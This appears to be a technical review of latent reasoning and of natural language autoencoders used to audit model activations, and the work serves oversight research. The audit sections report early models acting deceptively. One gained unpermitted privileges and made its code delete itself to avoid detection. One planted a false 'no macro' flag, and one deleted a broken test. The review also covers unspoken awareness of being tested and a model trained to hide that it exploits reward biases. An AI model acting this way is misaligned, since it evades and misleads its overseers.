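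With Llama-3.2-1B, this model solved 42.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and 64.1% for written reasoning. In a simpler one-phase version, removing the explanation loss lowered accuracy from 35.0% to 34.0%. A model for images and text also did better with the loss than without it. So the explanation loss doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on these tasks, and may improve it slightly.

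The image model also allowed a comparison with Heima, an earlier system that trains a separate decoder for each of its latent thoughts. Heima's decoders are all built on a model with eight billion parameters, while SELR uses one model with three billion. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated how closely the decoded text matched the reference solutions. SELR scored higher on all three parts: about 4.3 against 4.1 for the summary, 3.3 against 2.7 for the image description and 3.4 against 3.2 for the reasoning.

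The explanation loss trains the decoded text to match the reference, so these scores are weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. To measure faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's final answer. The average was about 0.5 when the answer was right and 0.25 when it was wrong, which they take as a sign that the text reflects real reasoning.

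A simpler explanation for the gap is that the decoder writes the reference solution regardless of the model's reasoning. Such a decoder would agree with the model whenever the model was right and disagree whenever it was wrong, without describing any of the model's errors. Faithful text should include the mistake that led to a wrong answer, so the two scores would be close together.

Like RECAP, SELR also has the weakness that the model may learn to store a fact only for the explanation, and the answer may not depend on that fact.

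### A frozen decoder and edited questions

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, build the translator before the reasoning model, reversing the usual order. In their system, FLaRe, an encoder first learns to compress a solution such as "9\*2=18, 18+3=21" into eight vectors of 512 numbers, and a decoder learns to write the solution back out. They then freeze the decoder and train another model to produce vectors of this kind from the question alone.

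It does so by flow matching, a technique that turns random noise into data in small steps. In training, the software mixes the compressed solution z with noise ε:

z(t) = (1 − t) · ε + t · z

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the solution. The model takes the question and the mixture as input and learns to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the solution. To solve a new problem, it starts from fresh noise and takes 20 steps, each in the direction it predicts. It then writes its answer from the resulting vectors. A second round of training uses new questions and keeps the vectors whose decoded solutions end in the right answer.

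A researcher can take the answer the model writes, or run the frozen decoder and take the last number in its text. On GSM8K, the finished model's own answers were right 59.1% of the time and the decoder's 62.6%. The decoder's higher score is a reason for caution, because some of its text doesn't show errors that are in the vectors it translates. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder writes token by token and can turn a slightly wrong set of vectors into a well-formed solution.

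They also found that better reconstruction didn't go with better reasoning. Across 66 versions of the encoder and decoder, the correlation between reconstruction and the accuracy of the decoded answers was −0.12. Going from 8 vectors to 32 raised exact reconstruction from 96.8% to 99.4%, but decoded accuracy fell from 53.2% to 32.3% because the model had more detail to generate correctly. Reconstruction here runs from text to vectors and back, the opposite direction from a natural language autoencoder, so the result doesn't transfer directly. Still, it is another case where choosing the highest reconstruction score would have produced a worse system.

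The twin test is the most useful part of this work for auditors. In one question, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model must work out his age three years later, which is 21. The twin question changes Ann's age to 8, so the answer is 19. The test runs the model on the twin, keeps its latent thoughts, and inserts them while the model answers the original question. An answer of 19 means the model followed the inserted thoughts, while 21 means it relied on the question.

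They built 824 such pairs. The table's last two columns cover only the pairs in which the edit changes an intermediate value, such as from 18 to 16. Coconut and CODI have no decoder, so their "text" is the top word for each vector.

| Model | Answer follows the inserted thoughts | Same, when the model solves both questions unaided | Text shows the twin's values | Text shows them and the answer follows |
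|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 97.2% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% | 44.7% | 6.4% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe, first round | 39.7% | 91.4% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second round | 37.3% | 76.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |

Coconut's vectors often showed the twin's values when its answer didn't follow the twin. CODI's answers, by contrast, followed the twin more often than its visible words did, so its vectors influenced the answer in ways those words didn't show. When FLaRe's answer followed the twin, its decoded text showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for CODI.

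FLaRe's remaining failures came mostly from poor reasoning. In nearly all cases where its answer matched neither question, it also got the twin wrong without any swap. The second round of training raised accuracy but lowered the share of answers that followed correct thoughts from 91% to 76%. The model had come to rely somewhat more on the question, and it got 39.3% of problems right with no latent thoughts at all. If developers keep training for accuracy, the readable part of the model may matter less and less, so they should repeat the twin test after each round.

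The test replaces all the vectors together, and the compressed solution ends with the answer, so the model could be copying that answer instead of computing it. In the apples problem, thoughts from a twin with 9 apples would contain both the 6 and the final 12, and the model could reply "12" without doubling the 6. To show that the model doubles the number left, a researcher would have to change only the 5 in the solution to a 6.

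FLaRe does offer a partial defence against the human simulator, the reader that recovers the prompt and guesses the reasoning. Because each run starts from different noise, one question leads to different thoughts. Sixteen runs gave an average of 3.4 different decoded answers per question after the first round of training, whereas a reader that only recovered the question would write the same thing every time. Also, the decoder never sees the question when it writes in symbols. (It can write ordinary sentences too, but for those it does receive the question.)

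### Learning the steps people expect

All of these models learned from written solutions, most of which GPT-4 generated in the style of school exercises. Such training data mostly contains solutions like "8 − 3 = 5, 5 × 2 = 10". If a model instead computed "8 × 2 = 16, 16 − 6 = 10", the decoder might still write the first version because training made it the likeliest text. FLaRe trained the reasoning model on several different solutions to many questions, which makes other routes possible, but the text can still only contain the kinds of steps that appeared in training.

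Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the steps they found may be readable because Coconut and CODI were trained on written steps, so the same methods might not work on a model that learned latent reasoning in some other way.

Aswal and colleagues tested how much readable steps show about a model's reasoning. They trained a control model on the same curriculum as Coconut, but replaced the activation that Coconut feeds back into itself with a fixed learned vector that is the same for every question. If readable steps came from the feedback, the control shouldn't have them.

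On logic puzzles, Coconut's latent thoughts put more and more probability on the correct path, which earlier researchers had interpreted as a search, but the control's did the same. The pattern disappeared in a version of Coconut that kept the feedback but was trained with a shuffled curriculum. On arithmetic, the control's vectors matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although the control solved only 26.4% of problems and CODI solved 41.8%. In every model, the order of the vectors matched the order of the written steps much less closely as the solution went on.

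This doesn't make the control's readable numbers meaningless, since the control also computes something at those positions. But it didn't need most of that computation, since removing its thought positions lowered its arithmetic accuracy only from 26.4% to 21.4%. A number can therefore be readable and still contribute little to the answer. For the shuffled version of Coconut, removing the thoughts even raised accuracy, from 30.8% to 39.1%.

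They then measured how much the vectors influence the output. They ran the model on one problem, switched to a different one, and put the first problem's activations back at chosen positions. The measure is

effect = 1 − (divergence after restoring) ÷ (divergence before restoring)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler distance from the model's original output. If switching problems gives a divergence of 2.0 and restoring some activations brings it down to 0.5, the effect is 0.75. On logic puzzles, restoring the latent thoughts had no effect. On arithmetic, restoring all of them together had the largest effect of anything they tried in Coconut and CODI, while single thoughts had small effects. An auditor who translates one latent thought at a time may therefore miss information that the model spreads over several.

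Part of each vector also matters more than the rest. Aswal and colleagues found the few directions to which the model's loss is most sensitive. Erasing those directions lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while erasing the same number of random directions didn't. The method doesn't show what the directions mean. Training readers to describe these directions first might improve them, though nobody in these studies has tried it.

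They conclude that researchers should treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and test them for influence before interpreting them. Their evidence comes from small models with six thoughts each. They also acknowledge that changing an activation can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself.

### A study that finds the thoughts faithful

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied larger models, with up to eight billion parameters, and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They describe latent thoughts as compressed, faithful records of reasoning steps, and the early thoughts as causal hubs.

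Their first argument relies on latent thoughts resembling written steps. They recorded a model's hidden state at the end of each written step and trained a linear map to predict it from the matching latent thoughts. The map raised the cosine similarity by 0.61 over the unchanged latent thoughts. The top word for a latent thought matched the written step 38% of the time. These results are hard to interpret because both vectors come from a model working on the same question, so some of the similarity may reflect shared names, numbers and topic. A stronger test would check whether the map's output is closer to the right step than to a wrong step for the same problem.

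The second argument comes from interventions.

| Change to the latent thoughts | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early one towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early one in the direction that makes the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Replace them with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem, for comparison | 95.0% |

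The middle two rows show that small edits can steer the model. This is useful for control but doesn't establish what the vectors contain, because a researcher who searches for a change that raises the probability of an answer will often find one. Chang and colleagues also used such edits to improve accuracy on several benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

The other rows fit poorly with the claim of faithfulness. If the vectors held the model's reasoning, removing them should change far more than a tenth of its answers. Swapping written reasoning between problems changed nearly every answer, while swapping latent thoughts changed 2.5%. Chang and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the shift, and report that swapped thoughts moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for text. But this shift is weak evidence that the thoughts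 contain a plan, because 97.5% of answers stayed the same.

These results agree better with the less favourable studies than the two conclusions do. They also suggest that how much a model uses its latent thoughts depends on the base model. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, Coconut improved on immediate answers by 16.3 points with GPT-2, but by only 5.6 points with Llama-3.2-1B. The share of its answers with a chain that passed the edited-question test was also lower with Llama, by up to 49 points. A stronger base model can solve more of these problems directly from the question, so it has less need for latent thoughts. CODI, which gained about 26 points with both models, had no such drop in readability.

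### Larger models

The September 2026 reports about GPT-6 Astra made people ask how readable latent reasoning would be in a large commercial model. The experiments on Coconut, CODI and FLaRe are a poor guide because they use models with at most eight billion parameters, mostly on problems that take a few lines of arithmetic. These models usually use a fixed number of latent thoughts, about six, and they learned from written solutions like those the readers then look for in the latent thoughts.

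A large model might instead learn to reason in vectors during its main training, with no written steps to imitate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that converting such vectors into words could fail. SELR and FLaRe would also have no labels unless developers made the model write out some of its reasoning too. The developers would then have to assume that the written reasoning follows the same steps as the reasoning in vectors.

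The twin test would still work, because it needs only pairs of questions with known answers and the ability to swap the vectors. Before training a reader, developers could use the test to find tasks where the model's answer depends on its latent thoughts. On other tasks, even an accurate translation would describe vectors that the model barely uses.

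## Using a reader in an audit

An audit often starts with a reply that nobody can explain. The auditor has the transcript and the model's activations to work from. Anthropic used readers to investigate such replies in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, two models from early 2026. Its researchers use the reader's text to form a hypothesis, then look for evidence that doesn't come from the reader.

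### From an odd reply to its cause

Developers usually train a reader for one layer, so the auditor mostly has to choose which tokens to read. Good candidates are the tokens just before the odd behaviour and the token that opens the assistant's turn, where a model often stores information about its upcoming reply. She samples explanations at each token and looks for recurring themes, because single details are often false. Then she forms a hypothesis from the themes and tests it, for example by changing the prompt or searching the training data.

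Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, Opus replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The reader's explanations referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", which suggested that the word wasn't the cause, though it looked like it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still replied in Russian.

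They then counted the languages named in the explanations for five transcripts, each of which switches to a different language. The eventual language appeared in the explanations long before the reply began, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. So the reader wasn't mentioning foreign languages at random.

Opus seemed to be drawing a firm conclusion from almost no evidence, and the team suspected a fault in its training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, training would have taught Opus to guess a user's "real" language from tiny cues. The team searched the data and found such examples. The search did not use the reader, so its results are good corroboration. A direct test would be to retrain Opus without those examples and see whether the switching stopped.

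The same procedure gave a less complete result for the rigged calculator, where Opus reported its own correct answer of 491 instead of the tool's 492. The attribution graph showed that Opus drew on both numbers when it replied, but more strongly on its own, which supports the reader's account of where the answer came from. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The team concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion rests on the reader alone, because the graph traces numbers and doesn't show intentions.

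### Editing an explanation to steer the model

When there is no training data to search, an auditor can test a hypothesis by editing an explanation and steering the target, as Anthropic's team did with the rabbit couplet and the reward for even numbers. The edit gives a direction, Δ, which she scales before adding it to the target's activation h:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

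new activation = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. If h has length 400 and α is 0.5, she adds a vector of length 200.

In the rabbit couplet, Opus stopped writing "rabbit" once α reached 0.5. But fewer than 80% of the couplets then ended in "mouse" or "house", because some of the text broke down into lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Only about half of the attempts worked, and the team suggests that this may be because the plan matters most at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or is partly lost in reconstruction.

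In the reward example, Opus always gave an odd number when its prompt lacked the reward formula, and almost always gave an even one when the prompt included it. The researchers edited five explanations of the formula's last token, averaged the resulting directions and added the average at that token. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did, and every reply was still a number. However, Opus's preference for even numbers changed with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt.

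This check isn't fully independent, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the reader. But the target was not trained with them. If the edit changes the target's behaviour as expected, the explanation probably corresponds to something the target uses.

### Cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its report on the model's testing, describes several cases from early versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It made the code remove itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The reader described this step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Sparse autoencoder features for strategic manipulation were active at the same point, so both methods indicated that the comment did not give the whole reason.

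In another case, Mythos Preview used macros after the user had forbidden them, and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the explanations described the variable as a signal to possible checkers.

The evidence is weaker for a third case, in which Mythos Preview deleted a test file that its own fix had broken. The explanations mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, and some described worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders. Anthropic is inclined to trust the reader because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. But the system prompt had said that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. A reader that recovered this information could have made up the worry, and would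 probably have done so at many tokens. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behaviour in either of these two cases.

The two tools can also give different impressions. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model left a gap and a comment asking the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the explanations described the workaround as a legitimate way to do the task. Anthropic reconciles the two by saying that the features reflected the act of getting round a check, which the model didn't consider wrong. That is plausible, but an auditor with only one of the tools would have reached a simpler conclusion with more confidence.

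### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but one of the reader's explanations of its hidden reasoning included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

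Nobody can directly check what Opus believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in three ways that should make a model more or less suspicious, and checked whether a measure based on the reader moved in the expected direction.

To measure this, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the explanation for each token. If any explanation referred to a test or benchmark, the whole transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

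First, the team compared tests with real use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The team took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Opus never mentioned a test. Opus said it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail scenario.

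Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate just above 5% on an evaluation is therefore hard to distinguish from the rate in ordinary use, but the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is well above that range.

Second, they steered the model. They made a vector from the difference between prompts that announced a test and matched prompts that didn't, then added or subtracted it at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the reader responds to that direction, but it is weaker evidence about what the model believes, because the researchers had put the vector into the same activations that the reader described.

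Third, they had Claude rewrite the users' prompts to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. Rewriting also removes the exam-like style, and a reader might recognise that style and report a test whether or not Opus had concluded it was being tested.

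All three results were as the hypothesis predicted. Each has another possible explanation, but that explanation is different for each result, so it is reasonable to conclude that the reader detects something related to awareness of testing.

The percentages are another matter. If each explanation has a probability p of being flagged, and the tokens are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript is

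1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and 22% when p is 0.5%. Reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the 22% to 39% without any change in the model. A figure of 20% therefore doesn't mean that Opus thought a test was 20% likely, or that it was suspicious in a fifth of transcripts. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was lower than the rate at which Opus voiced suspicion, because the 50 tokens had mostly missed the short passage where it did so, and explanations from neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. The measure is useful for comparing conditions when the number of tokens and the grader stay the same.

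For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the reader only to the colon that opens each assistant turn. In its automated audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal use, 7 of about 2,700 turns showed awareness. These figures are per turn, so they can't be compared with the Opus figures, which are per transcript. Anthropic also built a linear probe for awareness, but its results agreed only weakly with the reader's. Anthropic describes the probe as noisy, but the disagreement is still a good reason to check individual transcripts before relying on either.

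A model's awareness that it is being tested matters mainly if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested this without the reader, by suppressing vectors associated with being tested or monitored in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but was still less frequent than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

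### Finding a planted motive

A better way to test a reader is to audit a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score replies during training. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal its reason for doing so.

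The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search training data, and use a reader or a sparse autoencoder, both trained only on general text. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just listing odd habits.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of giving it the reader |
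|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of runs, compared with under 3% without the reader |
| All of it | Higher success rate |
| Only the part containing the invented study | No benefit, because searching alone worked well |

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, used the reader on the activations across the reply and found text about "known reward model biases". The reader did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual biases.

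The result without training data matters most, because a real hidden motive may not come from any identifiable documents. But Anthropic's figures imply that at least 85% of those audits failed. An auditor can run the agent several times. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would give a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% if the chance per run were 3%. She would then have to recognise the right report among about nine wrong ones.

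The reader's advantage may be overstated for two reasons. First, the team had changed an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules undervalued reports that used it. The change seems fair, but it favours the reader. Second, the reader started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights held some knowledge of the invented study. It could have written about reward models from that knowledge rather than from the activations, as the oracle did in the PersonaQA control. Feeding the reader activations from an ordinary Haiku would test this.

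### Behaviour that nobody planted

Readers have done much worse at explaining ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected replies in a large set of mostly real user prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

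They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

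The explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the Russian case, too, the reader supplied the theme, and the researchers established the rest by changing the vodka to champagne and searching the data. A full investigation of one behaviour by editing prompts also costs only roughly $1 to $2. To find out whether part of a prompt caused a reply, an auditor should remove that part and run the model again.

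*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a similar test, in which Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and a judge used the reader's text to decide whether the hint had caused each wrong answer. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the improved readers did clearly better. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

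### Running cost, layers and tokens

The reader writes about 500 tokens per explanation, so explaining the 50 tokens sampled from each transcript to measure awareness takes about 25,000 tokens. Anthropic could not run the reader on every token while training a model. To monitor Mythos Preview's training, it first used the sparse autoencoder, which takes far less computation, to flag transcripts where a worrying feature was unusually active. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the worst groups. An auditor can use the reader only on the few transcripts that remain.

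An auditor can also average neighbouring activations and read the average. With windows of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 625 explanations instead of 10,000. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on tasks in which a tool was broken and Qwen invented the missing result. The reader detected more of the inventions as the window widened, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. In the Taboo game, averaging only made the results worse, because the secret word was readable mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. The right window therefore depends on how long the model holds the information, which the auditor may not know in advance.

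An audit's success can depend on which layer the reader receives. The later-layer readers that missed the planted motive still mentioned some of the model's biases. For six of the Taboo models, a reader trained on layer 24 found the secret word more often when researchers gave it an earlier layer. A version that received 28 layers at once did better on these models and about as well or better elsewhere. If a theme is missing from a one-layer reader's output, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

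More training doesn't reliably help either. Scores on every test improved over the first 100 steps, but the reader later became worse at describing how Qwen had solved maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Developers should therefore use tests that resemble the audit to choose which version of the reader to use. The same researchers reduced false claims by adding a reward for accurate ones during a final phase of 50 steps. When they used a similar reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

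Auditors often have to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new reader for each copy would cost more than the audit, so auditors will usually have to reuse the original model's reader.

It is also worth having a stronger model read the transcript first. Qwen guessed a writer's native language or the period of a book better from the reader's text than from the document itself, so the reader brought out something that Qwen didn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, did much better than Qwen did with either text.

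### The Jacobian lens

A reader may also be unable to put some of what a model represents into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a method that approaches this problem from the other side, by looking only for what a model is ready to say. The Jacobian lens doesn't need a trained writer. It measures how a small change to an activation h at one layer affects the model's final-layer vectors, at the same token and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

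J = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

word scores = softmax( W · norm( J · h ) )

Each entry in the table J gives the average change in one number of the final vector when one number in the activation h increases slightly. Multiplying h by J estimates what the activation tends to contribute to the model's output, and W, the model's usual conversion, turns the result into a ranking of words. The logit lens skips J and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's encoding, so it often gives nonsense in earlier layers. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention something from its use of that information in one prompt.

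For the apples problem, the lens might list "five" and "double" at a middle layer, while a reader might write that five apples remain and the model will double them. The lens can't produce a fluent, made-up story about Sarah's marbles, and a single multiplication by a fixed table is unlikely to do the subtraction itself. If both the lens and the reader show the 5, an auditor has better grounds for thinking the activation contains it. But the word list doesn't show what the 5 counts or what gets doubled, and the basic method covers only concepts that fit in one token.

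The lens has found some of the same things as readers. In safety tests it returned words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when researchers removed the corresponding representations, hidden harmful tendencies could appear. In a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models, it returned "reward" and "bias". An auditor who saw only these two words would still have to work out that the model was exploiting the biases, whereas the reader's text sometimes stated this outright.

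The same research suggests that unverbalizable content is a serious concern. Most of the models' features lay outside the set of representations that the lens can express. With that set suppressed, a model could still write fluently and understand its input, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. A reader isn't limited to that set and might learn to describe some of the features outside it. Until someone measures how many, a probe or another direct test is safer for a property that a model may not be able to name.

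### Decisions that used a reader

The clearest practical result is the discovery of the faulty translation data for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also says it sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring had found in Mythos Preview, but this monitoring used sparse autoencoder features. In Anthropic's accounts of the cover-ups and the awareness of testing, the reader's text helps to explain behaviour, but no release decision is based on it.

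Later models followed the same pattern. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used readers to look for unspoken reasoning about graders. They found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of the training episodes they sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned grading. Anthropic released the model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes overall from the risk evaluations that the model is no more capable than the company's most capable model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model is aware when its reckless actions break rules. The card's summary attributes this finding to "interpretability analyses" in general, so it isn't clear how much a reader contributed.

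Other researchers have mostly tested readers on open models with planted secrets. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reader described the difference between an altered model's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most Taboo models. It also detected emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely, better than a method that used only the models' outputs. The best existing methods for comparing models still did better than the reader. To run such tests on a commercial model, an outside auditor would need the developer to provide access to its activations and, to train a reader in the usual way, a copy of the model itself.
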